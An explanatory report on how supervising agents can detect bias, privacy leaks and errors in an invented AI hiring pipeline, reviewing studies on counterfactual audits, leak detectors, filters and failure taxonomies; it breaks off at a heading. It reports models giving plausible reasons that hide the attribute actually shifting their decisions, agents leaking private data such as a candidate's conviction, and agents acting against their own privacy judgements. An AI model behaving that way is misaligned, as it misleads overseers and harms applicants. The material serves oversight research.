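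The audit by Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, shows how reassuring an automated report can look. AI agents wrote CVs for five jobs and nine variations of each, changing details such as sex, age, commuting distance, languages and disability. A model then ranked the candidates. None of the 90 checks failed, and four results needed investigation, including one for the neutral baseline CVs.

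Every variation changed at least two attributes, so the audit can't isolate the effect of any one. It also ranked each variation only against other CVs with the same variation. If the model took ten points off every older woman with a disability, the order among those women would stay the same. Eight of the nine measures depend on that order, so only the average score would reveal the penalty. The average scores rose very slightly for all nine variations, which gives no sign of such a penalty. Yashwant and colleagues present the audit as a worked example with synthetic CVs and make no claim about any system in use.

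### Stated reasons

Checking the worker agent's reasoning for mentions of sex or ethnicity isn't enough to detect bias, although it would take much less work. Arcuschin and colleagues show why. They gave seven models applications for jobs, loans and university places. A language model suggested attributes that might affect the decisions and, for each one, wrote pairs of applications that differed in it. A statistical test then identified the attributes that did shift the decisions, and another model checked whether the stated reasons cited them. An attribute counted as hidden if the reasons cited it in no more than 30% of the cases in which the decision had changed.

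In hiring, hidden attributes shifted the interview rate by about 3 to 5 percentage points. In a loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one on the grounds that the applicant's debts were an insurmountable problem, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion, and a supervisor reading either one would have found a sensible argument about debt. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 points more often.

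Arcuschin and colleagues also tested their method on 40 biases that they planted by instructing a model to act on certain attributes without admitting it. The method found 34 of them, or 85%. It may find a smaller share of natural biases, because it can test only the attributes that the language model suggests. It also can't determine whether an influence is unfair. For example, one model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, which the job description didn't ask for but some employers would value.

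All the hidden gender effects favoured women, and all the hidden ethnic effects favoured minorities. This fits the low scores for white men's names in AgentFairBench. Field experiments with human employers, which Yashwant and colleagues review, found the reverse for race, with more replies going to applicants with white-sounding names. A supervisor that looked only for bias against women and minorities would miss these effects, so it should test for a gap in either direction. Most of these experiments used US names and categories, so they are weak evidence about how a model would treat a Polish name.

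### Testing the whole pipeline

Testing each agent separately shows which one to repair, but it can miss bias that arises when agents work together. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) found that the bias of individual models didn't predict the bias of a group. They had teams of three models discuss whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, or was a bad credit risk, until the models agreed. On one measure, the gap in accuracy between men and women, the models in one team scored 0.108, 0.109 and 0.115 when they worked alone. Together they scored 0.133 or 0.136, depending on the format of the discussion.

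This increase could be noise. The income test had 488 cases, and with accuracy near 80% the standard error of such a gap is roughly four percentage points, more than the rise from 11.5 to 13.6. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because the models and the teams answered the same questions. Across all the teams, bias typically fell slightly. The wide variation in results is better evidence for Madigan and colleagues' conclusion. In the worst 5% of comparisons on the income data, the accuracy gap grew by at least 38%, while another team ended up with a smaller gap than any of its members.

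These models debated, whereas the agents in a hiring pipeline pass work along, so the numbers don't apply to them. But a pipeline can hide bias simply because each agent is tested separately. Suppose the reading agent wrote slightly less detailed summaries for people with Polish names. The scoring agent would pass any test that changed only the name in its input, because the missing detail would already be gone from the summary. A test of the reading agent would produce two summaries with slightly different wording, but no decisions to compare.

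To test whether an applicant's name affects the final decision, the supervisor has to change the name on the CV and run the whole pipeline through to the invitation or rejection. For a weekly sample of 1,000 applications, this would add about 10% to the pipeline's workload. If the full run reveals a bias, separate tests of individual stages are still useful for locating it.

### Bias in the supervisor's own verdicts

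A supervisor can also be biased itself. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, studied language models that grade call centre staff, a job much like the quality supervisor's. They varied 13 features of identity, context and behavioural style, and counted how often a yes-or-no verdict reversed. According to Basu and Chakraborty, between 5.4% and 13% of verdicts reversed across 18 models.

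That range covers all three kinds of feature, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a worker's identity. Some of the reversals may also be ordinary instability, since trivial edits changed about 5% of decisions in Basu and Chakraborty's own tests. Still, if a grade can depend on features unrelated to the quality of the work, an employer shouldn't assume that its supervising agent is neutral.

In the invented pipeline, the quality supervisor wrongly flags 10% of sound cases. If a quarter of the applicants had Polish names, the rate could be 16% for them and 8% for everyone else. Sound applications from people with Polish names would then wait for a recruiter twice as often, and the overall false alarm rate would not show this. The employer would have to calculate the supervisor's error rates separately for each group, and test the supervisor as well as the worker agents with counterfactual pairs.

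Detectors of biased wording protect some groups better than others. Majumdar and colleagues compared the share of biased texts that models missed for each group. The gap between the best-protected and worst-protected groups was about 60 percentage points for two of the smaller general models when the instructions contained no examples, and about 20 points for the best specially trained models. Even these specially trained models missed many more texts that targeted two attributes at once, such as gender and ethnicity. In the typo experiment, the judges' new verdicts of bias also varied by topic. When Ryu and colleagues combined typos with informal spelling and missing punctuation, 102 of the new verdicts were on questions about religion and 39 were on questions about gender.

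### Choosing a definition of fairness

All these tests require somebody to decide what fair treatment means, and the usual definitions conflict. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, with 300 qualified in A and 240 in B. In both groups, the pipeline interviews 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| Definition | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
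| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants who get an interview | 31% | 27% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants who get an interview | 80% | 80% |
| Equalised odds | The same share, and the share of unqualified applicants who get one | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% |
| Precision parity | Share of interviewed applicants who are qualified | 77% | 72% |

The pipeline is fair by two of these definitions and unfair by the other two. Better engineering wouldn't fully solve this, because even a pipeline that interviewed exactly the qualified applicants would interview 30% of group A and 24% of group B. To equalise those rates, the employer would have to interview 60 unqualified people from group B, turn away 60 qualified people from group A, or do some of each. Morla and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can't avoid such conflicts either.

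A supervisor can calculate every row of the table, but choosing between the rows is a moral and legal decision. It depends partly on why fewer people in group B are qualified, and on whether the employer thinks it should help to correct that. Someone accountable for the decision has to make it, preferably before seeing any results. Yashwant and colleagues similarly recommend fixing the pass marks in advance, because an auditor who can change them afterwards will be tempted to do so until the report looks good.

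Every definition in the table except demographic parity also depends on knowing who is qualified. If the employer judges this from the reading agent's summaries, Nowak counts as unqualified, and rejecting her makes the pipeline look more accurate.

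## Can a supervising agent detect privacy breaches?

A supervisor can find a privacy breach in a single message, whereas it usually needs many cases to find a biased decision. But deciding what counts as a breach is difficult. Agnieszka Nowak told the employer about her dialysis herself, so whether an agent breaches her privacy depends on who else it tells, and why.

### What counts as a breach

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which somebody gave it. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a flow by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes. A flow that violates the norms in any of these respects is a breach. Nowak wrote her sentence about dialysis to get a suitable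 interview time, so a recruiter who arranges interviews could properly receive it, but the scoring agent could not.

The theory doesn't supply the norms, and people disagree about them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, asked a person to check the privacy rules a language model had written for a set of test tasks. The checker agreed with 94% of the items the model had marked as protected. One disagreement was about a guest's personal preferences, which the checker thought hotel staff could use to give better service.

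Data minimisation, the principle that each party receives only the personal data its task requires, is narrower and easier to test. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) turns it into a test with two lists. V contains all the sensitive fields in a case, and A contains the few that the task needs. A channel is any path that data can take, such as a message or a stored file.

breach = a field that is in V but not in A appears in a channel

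Different agents need different fields, so each recipient should have its own list A. Suppose the invented employer adds a scheduling agent to its pipeline to book the interviews. Its lists might look like this for Nowak:

| Field | Scoring agent | Scheduling agent | Writing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | No | Yes | Yes |
| Email address | No | No | Yes |
| Degree in finance | Yes | No | No |
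| Prefers afternoons | No | Yes | No |
| Has dialysis | No | No | No |

Once the scheduling agent has chosen a time, the writing agent needs only that time. Withholding the name from the scoring agent also removes the most direct way for the name to influence the score.

### How often agents pass on too much

El Yagoubi and colleagues applied their test to 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. Five models attempted each scenario both as a single agent and as a pair in which a coordinator passed work to a second agent. This produced 4,979 usable runs, each containing both versions.

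The paper identifies seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, shared memory, logs, and files the agents create. It measures three of these at scale.

| Channel | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of the two agents | 46.7% |
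| Any of the three channels, two agents | 68.9% |

The pairs leaked less in their outputs than the single agents did, but more overall because they also leaked through internal channels. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that the pairs' more structured instructions may partly explain the lower leakage in outputs.

The paper's best-known figure, 41.7%, is the share of all runs in which an internal channel leaked but the final output was clean. The paper's summary presents it as the share of violations that checks of the final output miss, but the total includes runs without a leak. Only 68.9% of runs leaked at all, so even a perfect output check would have missed 41.7 / 68.9, or about 61%, of the leaking runs.

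A supervisor that read only the messages would have seen a leak in nearly all of them. In a separate test with fewer scenarios, an output filter cut leaks in final outputs from 48% to 1% but left the rate in messages between agents at 31%. Checking the messages between agents is therefore much more valuable for privacy than checking the final output.

These rates depend on a strict definition of a breach. If one agent sends another a patient's diagnosis when only the appointment time matters, the run counts as leaking even if no outsider sees the message. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that such a message breaks a policy and increases the risk of a later disclosure, but isn't necessarily a breach of confidentiality.

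The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as a leak. Its formal test permits the fields that the task needs, but one of its lists of definitions treats every sensitive field as unauthorised inside the system. Under that stricter rule, an agent that passed on a patient's name to book an appointment would be leaking.

Half of the scenarios included an attack, such as a malicious instruction in a web page. Messages leaked about as often during ordinary work with no attack (69.3% of runs) as under a weak attack (70.6%) or a strong one (66.3%). These figures contradict the paper's claim that the attacks partly explain the high leak rate in messages.

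The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Results also varied widely between them, with messages leaking in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large.

### Newer agents

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) reused 485 of these scenarios with four models and teams of up to ten agents. With their main model, Qwen3-32B, a protected detail leaked somewhere in 60.6% to 62.8% of scenarios, so adding agents barely changed how often leaks happened, but it did change who received the detail. In a team of seven with a hierarchy, the detail reached an agent outside the original pair in about half of the scenarios.

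The rate for such added agents was 57% to 66% with GPT-5-mini but 9% to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The framework, the software that connects the agents, also mattered. With the same model and scenarios, leak rates ranged from 0.3% to 43.4% across eight frameworks.

Guo and colleagues tested 12 combinations of recent models and frameworks on 936 office tasks, and counted a leak only when protected information reached a person or place that shouldn't have it. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. Over five runs of each task, Opus 5 leaked at least once in 46.0% of the tasks. One run without a leak is therefore weak evidence that an agent won't leak when it repeats the task.

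In one task, a recruiting coordinator asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to email an engineering manager an update on the job candidates. The coordinator wanted the email to be complete and precise, and to use the source's own wording where it affected a candidate's standing. The agent copied a note from a background check into the email, saying that one applicant had disclosed a minor criminal conviction from 2017. The manager was entitled to know the applicant's status and qualifications, but not about the conviction.

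These rates come from a stress test and would probably be lower in ordinary office work. Guo and colleagues reworded the requests to tempt agents into sharing too much, and kept only the tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The choice of tasks can greatly affect the rates. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had the lowest rates in Ogundoyin and Ikram's comparison of models, leaked in 93.7% of Guo and colleagues' tasks. Still, the results show that newer models have not solved the problem.

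Both studies found that agents protect recognisable identifiers better than facts whose sensitivity depends on context. In Guo and colleagues' tasks, agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 84.7% of personal preferences. In one of Ogundoyin and Ikram's set-ups, Gemini 3.7 Flash forwarded identifiers and amounts, such as phone numbers and salaries, in at most 3.7% of cases, but criminal history in 63.6%. Simple detectors miss the kinds of facts that agents leak most.

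### Markers, patterns and judges

El Yagoubi and colleagues used three kinds of detector. The simplest searches messages for markers, unique strings that a tester has hidden in the sensitive data. Finding a marker in a message proves that the data has leaked, so this method raises no false alarms. But it finds only verbatim copies, and it works only in tests because real candidates' applications contain no markers.

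Pattern matching is a deterministic check for data with a known structure, such as a card number whose digits satisfy a checksum or a standard diagnosis code. It can mistake an internal ticket number for a US social security number, and it can miss formats it has no rule for. Ogundoyin and Ikram's detector found 19.6% of local phone numbers before they added a rule for that format and 99.3% afterwards. No such rule exists for private information without a fixed format, such as a sentence about someone's dialysis.

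An LLM judge reads the text and decides whether it discloses a protected fact, however that fact is worded. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 labelled texts.

| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Markers and patterns | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| LLM judge | 92.6% | 4.8% or 6.2% |

(The paper gives both false alarm rates for the judge in different places.)

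The judge does better because it can catch paraphrased leaks. Of the leaks that the full system detected, 82% contained no marker or pattern that revealed them. An agent might write that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" without giving the diagnostic code, or that an account holds more than $50,000 without giving the balance. If the reading agent wrote that Nowak "has regular hospital treatment", a search for "dialysis" would miss it.

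Suppose 500 of the invented pipeline's 10,000 weekly summaries contain something the scoring agent shouldn't see. At these rates, markers and patterns would find 90 of them, and the judge would find 463. The judge would also flag between 456 and 589 acceptable summaries, so about half of its flags would be wrong. If it deleted whatever it flagged, it would remove useful information from hundreds of applications.

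In 46 of 50 tasks, Guo and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with a person about whether there had been a leak. Its task was easier than most supervisors' because it received a list of the protected facts in each case and the recipients who shouldn't get them. A judge that has to work out what is sensitive may do much worse.

Judges also have trouble with vague or negative statements. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that their judge still objected after "pending harassment lawsuit" was changed to "pending legal matter", and that it counted "no criminal history" as a disclosure. A clean record is also information about a person, so whether the second objection is right depends on exactly how a protected fact is defined.

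Private information is harder to detect when it can only be inferred than when it is paraphrased. Suppose one message in the hiring pipeline said that Nowak was unavailable on Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings, and another said that she wanted an interview near a hospital. Neither message states a medical condition, but a reader with both could make a good guess at one.

Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for this kind of leak in nearly 180,000 messages and combinations of messages or agents. Their judge flagged 550 cases, but they checked each one by hand and rejected them all. This is mildly reassuring, but they didn't check the judge's negative verdicts in the same way, so it could have missed real inferences. Also, many of the protected facts were invented numbers, which nobody could guess from context. Patil and colleagues, whose earlier work they review, found that an attacker could combine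 harmless answers from several agents to reconstruct a private fact.

A supervisor can't block everything that would let an agent guess private information. A scheduling agent needs to know that someone prefers afternoons, even though that preference is slight evidence of a medical condition.

### Filtering messages by recipient

PrivacyChecker, a method from *Privacy in Action* (2025), applies contextual integrity by prompting the worker agent to identify each flow of information and judge whether it is appropriate before acting. This reduced the leak rate from 33.06% to 8.32% for GPT-4o, and from 36.08% to 7.30% for DeepSeek-R1.

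Some of the remaining leaks came from agents that judged a flow correctly but then acted against that judgement. According to Ogundoyin and Ikram, the same work found that models recognised sensitive content 98% of the time but leaked it in about a third of interactions. This is a good reason to have a separate supervisor, which can enforce a judgement that the worker agent makes and then ignores.

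El Yagoubi and colleagues tried such a filter on messages and shared memory in 120 scenarios. It masked every field that the channel's list didn't permit. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. But task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the masked data.

Ogundoyin and Ikram built a more selective filter called RECONS. It detects sensitive details, decides whether the recipient may have them, and if not, disguises, rewrites or deletes them. Without a filter, 96.7% of the details that should have been withheld remained visible to an unauthorised recipient. RECONS reduced this to 29.25%, about the same as a filter that deleted every sensitive detail it found (28.3%). RECONS also kept 94.1% of the details that recipients were entitled to see, while the other filter kept 20.5%.

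This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of the difference comes from 10 of the 405 test scenarios. The same table also gives a score of 0% for using no filter, even though that should have kept everything. A fixed list of permitted fields, which ignored the recipient, did about as well as RECONS, leaving 29.81% of the forbidden details visible and keeping all the permitted ones. Tailoring the decision to each recipient makes sense in principle, but this experiment shows little benefit from it.

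The evidence about what went wrong is much stronger. When a forbidden detail remained visible, RECONS had never detected it in 95.5% of cases. RECONS did worst on facts that depend on context, such as diagnoses and internal assessments, and let 55.7% of these facts through. The judge inside RECONS had found 39 of 40 leaks in a small preliminary test, so a good result on a hand-picked sample may not carry over to a whole pipeline.

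### Who should write the rules

A filter needs a policy, and an employer might want a language model to write it. Thornton and colleagues tested this with an invented clinic that had 105 documents and 24 people who might request them. A deterministic gate between the documents and the AI assistant read each document's label and checked whether the person asking had a permitted role and, for sensitive records, a recognised relationship with the patient. With labels written by people, the gate followed the policy in all 2,520 combinations of person and document, which mostly confirms that the program worked as designed.

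The researchers then had six language models write the labels. The models chose the right level of sensitivity for 78% to 86% of the documents, but the worst set-up gave the right list of permitted roles for only 23%. This result alone doesn't prove that the models were wrong, because there can be more than one reasonable answer to who should see a document. But the models were also inconsistent. When the same model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed.

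Thornton and colleagues also used 214 flows of information from court cases about HIPAA, the US law on health privacy. The best set-up classified 87.8% of them correctly, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. A program that permitted everything would have classified 194 of the 214 correctly, or 90.7%.

They conclude that models can describe what a document contains but shouldn't decide who receives it. For the invented employer, this means a person should fill in the table of permitted fields, and the supervisor should enforce it. The supervisor would also have to work field by field. The clinic's gate handles whole documents, so it could only pass on all of Nowak's letter or none of it.

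### Tracking data with labels

Information-flow control tracks data with labels, so it doesn't have to recognise sensitive facts in every message. A program labels the data at its source and passes the label on to anything derived from it. Before an agent sends something out, the program checks the labels against a fixed rule. The confidentiality rule in *Flowsh* (2026) permits sending only if every recipient may read the data. Paraphrasing doesn't defeat this method, because the label stays attached to the reworded text.

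Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's input influenced its output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) therefore gives the output the labels of everything the model has read, which is safe but can be overcautious. If the reading agent opens Nowak's letter, its whole summary gets a health label, and the scoring agent can't receive any of it, including her qualifications. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls the general problem label explosion, where every piece of data eventually carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

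One remedy is to work out which inputs influenced an answer and generate it again from those alone. More simply, the employer could have one agent summarise the CV without opening the letter. The summary would then have no health label unless the CV mentioned her health.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement outside the model can work. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) kept leaks between 0% and 3.3% in tests where people tried to extract private data. It scored 72.4% for useful work, against 75.9% for the best alternative. But labels can't correct a bad policy. *SPA* (2026) points out that when developers write detailed rules for each tool, the guarantees depend on those rules being correct and complete.

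### Keeping the data apart

The safest way to stop an agent from leaking a fact is never to give it the fact. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* proposes a design based on this, called federated silos. Each agent has access to one kind of personal data and can't send messages to the others. It sends its answers only to a coordinator, and makes them less precise first, for example by replacing an exact income with a range. The coordinator asks only the agents that a task requires and combines their answers.

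In the paper's example, someone asks for an affordable treatment for high blood pressure. A medical agent reports the suitable treatments, a financial agent reports in general terms what the person can pay, and the coordinator presents both answers. The medical agent never receives information about the person's debts, so the debts can't influence its advice.

In the hiring pipeline, one agent could read Nowak's letter and report her availability, while another read her CV and reported her qualifications. The agent reading the letter might still report "afternoons, because of dialysis". The employer could prevent this by accepting only three answers from it: morning, afternoon or either. A deterministic check can enforce that rule perfectly, so no judge has to decide whether a sentence is too revealing. An application form that asked for preferred times would be simpler still, although some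 candidates would probably give their reasons in the letter anyway.

The paper proposes the silos but doesn't test them. Dividing the work doesn't seem to be enough alone, because separating the agents' roles reduced internal leaks only from 31% to 28% in AgentLeak's tests of defences. The coordinator can also combine answers from different silos, so it could infer things that none of the other agents could. The design makes some supervision harder too, because the quality supervisor still needs the CV and would have to be exempt from the separation.

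### The supervisor as a privacy risk

A supervisor that checks every message also reads the ones that should never have been sent. It may also need a list of the protected facts to recognise them. In the invented pipeline, the privacy supervisor would therefore have more personal data than any of the agents it checks. If it kept full traces for a year, its logs would cover 520,000 applications.

Sensitive data already often leaks into agents' logs. El Yagoubi and colleagues checked the logs from 100 scenarios per model and found sensitive data in more than 60% of scenarios for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent such data to outside tools in 74% of scenarios, but the data appeared in its logs in 85%, because the model also logged facts that it then withheld from the tools. A supervisor that explains its verdicts can cause the same problem. For example, "Blocked because the candidate has dialysis"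 records the treatment in a new file that the employer's technical staff may be able to read.

Data protection law applies even to data that stays inside a company. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires data minimisation in Article 5 and data protection by design in Article 25. El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that unnecessary sharing between agents may break these rules even if nobody outside the company sees the data. They say HIPAA, which limits many uses of health data to the minimum necessary, and Quebec's Law 25 have similar implications. They also note that the legal classification of data flows between agents is unsettled.

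If this argument is right, it should apply to supervisors too, since they also receive the data. An employer would need a reason for each kind of data it gives the supervisor, and a limit on how long it keeps the logs. The GDPR also requires organisations to tell people how their data is used, so the employer may have to explain the checking to candidates. El Yagoubi and colleagues recommend that organisations assess the privacy risks of internal channels before deploying such a system, and set rules for keeping and deleting the logs.

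Their own test system is a partial model. The judge received only a piece of the trace and a masked case number, its stored verdicts left out the sensitive values, and the full traces remained in encrypted storage. The employer's supervisor could record "health detail in the message to the scoring agent" without naming the condition. A recruiter checking whether that flag was correct would still need to see the original sentence, so the employer couldn't delete the trace until somebody had reviewed the case.

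## Can a supervising agent catch errors and poor work?

The quality supervisor has the broadest job of the three supervisors in the invented hiring pipeline. It has to catch a wrong sum, a missing fact, and a letter that is accurate but doesn't help the reader. Whether it can do this depends largely on what it compares the work with.

### What a quality check rests on

The most reliable checks compare the work with something outside the model. A supervisor can run the program that a coding agent wrote, recalculate an invoice, or check a summary against the original document. In one test of the rule-based checker Maat, Elina planted an error that raised an insurance payout to €1,310. Maat stopped the payment because the contract gave only €810.

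A supervisor can also grade the work against a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "the letter names the job". If its developers ask only whether the work is good, it can give a general opinion instead.

This choice matters a lot in cases like Agnieszka Nowak's, where the reading agent did not recognise her Polish degree, the *licencjat*, and left it out of the summary.

| Check | What the judge receives | Likely verdict on Nowak's file |
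|---|---|---|
| General opinion | Summary, score and letter | Pass: a score of 58 suits the summary, and the letter is polite |
| Rubric | The same, plus a criterion that the summary must state a degree | Fail, but so would the file of anyone who never went to university |
| Comparison with the source | CV and summary | Fail: the CV lists a *licencjat* in finance and the summary doesn't |

The rubric gives the right verdict partly by luck, because it would also pass a summary that listed the wrong degree. A rubric makes a judge check the same points every time and gives people something specific to dispute, but it adds no facts about the candidate. It works best when its criteria require outside evidence, as "every qualification on the CV appears in the summary at the right level" does.

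A supervisor's check is stronger when it uses evidence the worker agent didn't produce. If the worker summarizes a CV, for example, the supervisor can compare the summary with the CV. A judge that gives a general opinion has only the worker's account and its own training to rely on, so it can mistake a fluent error for the truth. It may also make the same mistakes as the worker.

When comparing the work with a source, the judge still has to understand the source, and the comparison can't show whether the CV is true.

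For some work, a supervising agent has no outside source to check against. No document can settle whether a rejection letter is kind or an interview question is good. For other work, the evidence comes too late or never. The employer may know in a year whether the accounts assistant it hired is any good, but it will never know how Nowak, whom it didn't hire, would have done. In these cases, a rubric written by people who know the job is probably the best option.

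### How teams of agents fail

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is the best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems. It has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it from a close reading of 150 traces. An LLM judge then applied it to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

| Category | Share of failures | Typical failures | Example from the hiring pipeline |
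|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores the task's requirements, leaves its role, repeats steps or loses earlier messages | The scoring agent uses the requirements of a different job |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent withholds information, ignores another agent's input or drifts off the task | The reading agent leaves a degree out of the summary |
| Task verification | 23.5% | The system stops too early, or checks its result badly or not at all | The quality supervisor approves a summary without opening the CV |

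The last category probably understates how much poor checking matters, because a design fault that spoils the final result has also got past whatever checks the system had.

Some of the systems already had an agent to check the work, but its checks were often shallow. In one case, the agent checked that a chess program compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess. Compiling a program provides evidence from outside the model, but such evidence doesn't help much if it doesn't show whether the program does what it should. Cemri and colleagues added a check against the task's overall goal to one coding system and measured a 15.6% improvement in task success.

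The traces came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so newer systems may fail in different proportions. MAST also describes agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that serve different people and keep some information private, and it identifies failures with no equivalent in MAST. If Nowak had her own agent to arrange interviews, for instance, the employer's supervisor would see only part of what went wrong between the two agents.

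### How an early error spreads

An agent generally accepts what the previous agent gives it. The scoring agent in the hiring pipeline doesn't have Nowak's CV, so it treats the empty degree field as a fact about her. The writing agent then treats her score of 58 as a fact, and each step is reasonable given the one before.

*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) describes this pattern in agents that retrieve documents and answer from them. (A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support.) The later steps are consistent with each other but rest on a falsehood, so a supervisor that checks each step against the previous one will find nothing wrong. Doubt can also be lost between steps. If the reading agent wrote "possibly a vocational licence", the scoring agent might record "no degree", and the letter might tell Nowak that she lacks the required qualification.

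In a similar case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), later agents in a chain committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

A simple formula shows why long chains are risky. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

probability that the whole chain succeeds = pⁿ

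With a 95% success rate at each step, a chain of three agents succeeds 86% of the time and a chain of 15 only 46%. Elina uses this calculation as a rough guide but points out that real steps aren't independent, since later agents may worsen an error or correct it. In Elina's software development workflow, the agents often went back to the original specification, so they repaired many errors themselves and Maat had little to add. The invented employer could likewise give the scoring agent the CV, but the agent would then see Nowak's name, which it isn't allowed to see under the privacy rules.

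In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors shrank more often than they grew when two or three models answered a question in turn, each seeing all the earlier answers. The questions covered topics from DNA to the Roman Empire. In chains of three models, a hallucination score between 0 and 1 fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The researchers also followed individual claims from one answer to the next, and found that 54.6% of the transitions corrected or weakened a false claim, while 7.3% made one worse.

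However, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute this to models removing or spoiling true claims while correcting false ones. A single model that could look up documents reached 0.798, which is a little more evidence for relying on outside sources.

The hallucination score may also have fallen because Llama 3 70B, which seems to have always answered third, hallucinates less by this measure, even if no model corrected another. The average for GPT-5.3 is identical, to six decimal places, to the average for first answers, and the average for Llama is identical to the score for third answers, so the three models seem to have always answered in the same order.

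The experiment also gave every model the same job of improving the answer. In the hiring pipeline, the scoring agent has a different job and no reason to rewrite the reading agent's summary, so it would probably correct fewer errors.

### What a central check adds

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with and without a central check. It tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, each with the same reasoning budget. In the independent teams, agents worked in parallel and the system joined their results without comparing them. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator divided up the work and cross-checked the results before combining them. The table also includes teams whose members debated each other's answers.

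| Structure | Tasks failed | Error amplification in the trace | Reasoning turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53% | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent team | 63% | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Centralised team | 54% | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Debating team | 52% | 7.8 | 26.1 |

The amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused within the trace. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent. The failure rates are a better guide to the quality of the results, and they differ much less.

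Independent teams, which divided the work without checking it, failed 63% of tasks. Centralised teams, which also checked the work, failed 54%. This is a useful improvement, but centralised teams still did no better on average than a single agent doing the whole task, and they took nearly four times as many turns.

The averages combine very different results across tasks. In financial analysis, a centralised team succeeded in 63.1% of tasks and a single agent in 34.9%. In a planning game, where each step depended on the last, the centralised team's rate was 28.2% and the single agent's was 56.8%. Kim and colleagues explain that financial questions divide into parts that agents can research separately, and that numerical answers are easier to verify.

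Central checks were also better at finding some errors than others. Independent teams failed to use information they had already established at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. Nowak's missing degree is roughly this kind of error. Accumulated calculation errors fell less, from 23.2% to 18.3%, and a deterministic check would probably work better for those.

These results are limited evidence about the hiring pipeline. The orchestrator both directed and checked the work, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of checking. The independent agents also worked in parallel, whereas each agent in a pipeline passes its result to the next.

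### Corrections that arrive late

When agents repeatedly revise a shared answer, a supervisor may correct a version that they have already changed. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyses this problem mathematically. If we ignore the agents' influence on each other and assume that each correction is two rounds late, his model reduces to

next error = current error − strength × error two rounds ago

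Suppose an estimate has been 10 too high for three rounds, and the supervisor corrects it by subtracting 80% of the error it observed. The error falls to 2. But the supervisor is still responding to the old error of 10, so it subtracts 8 twice more, which takes the error to −6 and then −14. The estimate then reaches 15.6 too low and later more than 21 too high. Each swing is larger than the last, even though every correction would have been sensible when the supervisor observed the error.

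In this simplified version, the error dies away only if the correction strength is below about 0.62. The limit is 1 for a delay of one round and about 0.28 for a delay of five. A slow supervisor should therefore make smaller corrections, or check that the error still exists before correcting it.

The evidence from real models is weaker. In an exploratory experiment with numerical estimates, five of six models' errors varied more when the delay was longer. A later study with 400 factual questions was inconclusive about whether delay made the answers more or less stable, largely because the models often declined to answer. Itkin therefore makes no general claim about factual checking.

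The invented pipeline doesn't have this problem, because each agent writes once and passes its work on. The problem could arise if the employer let the scoring agent and the quality supervisor revise a score together over many rounds.

### Looking for unusual runs

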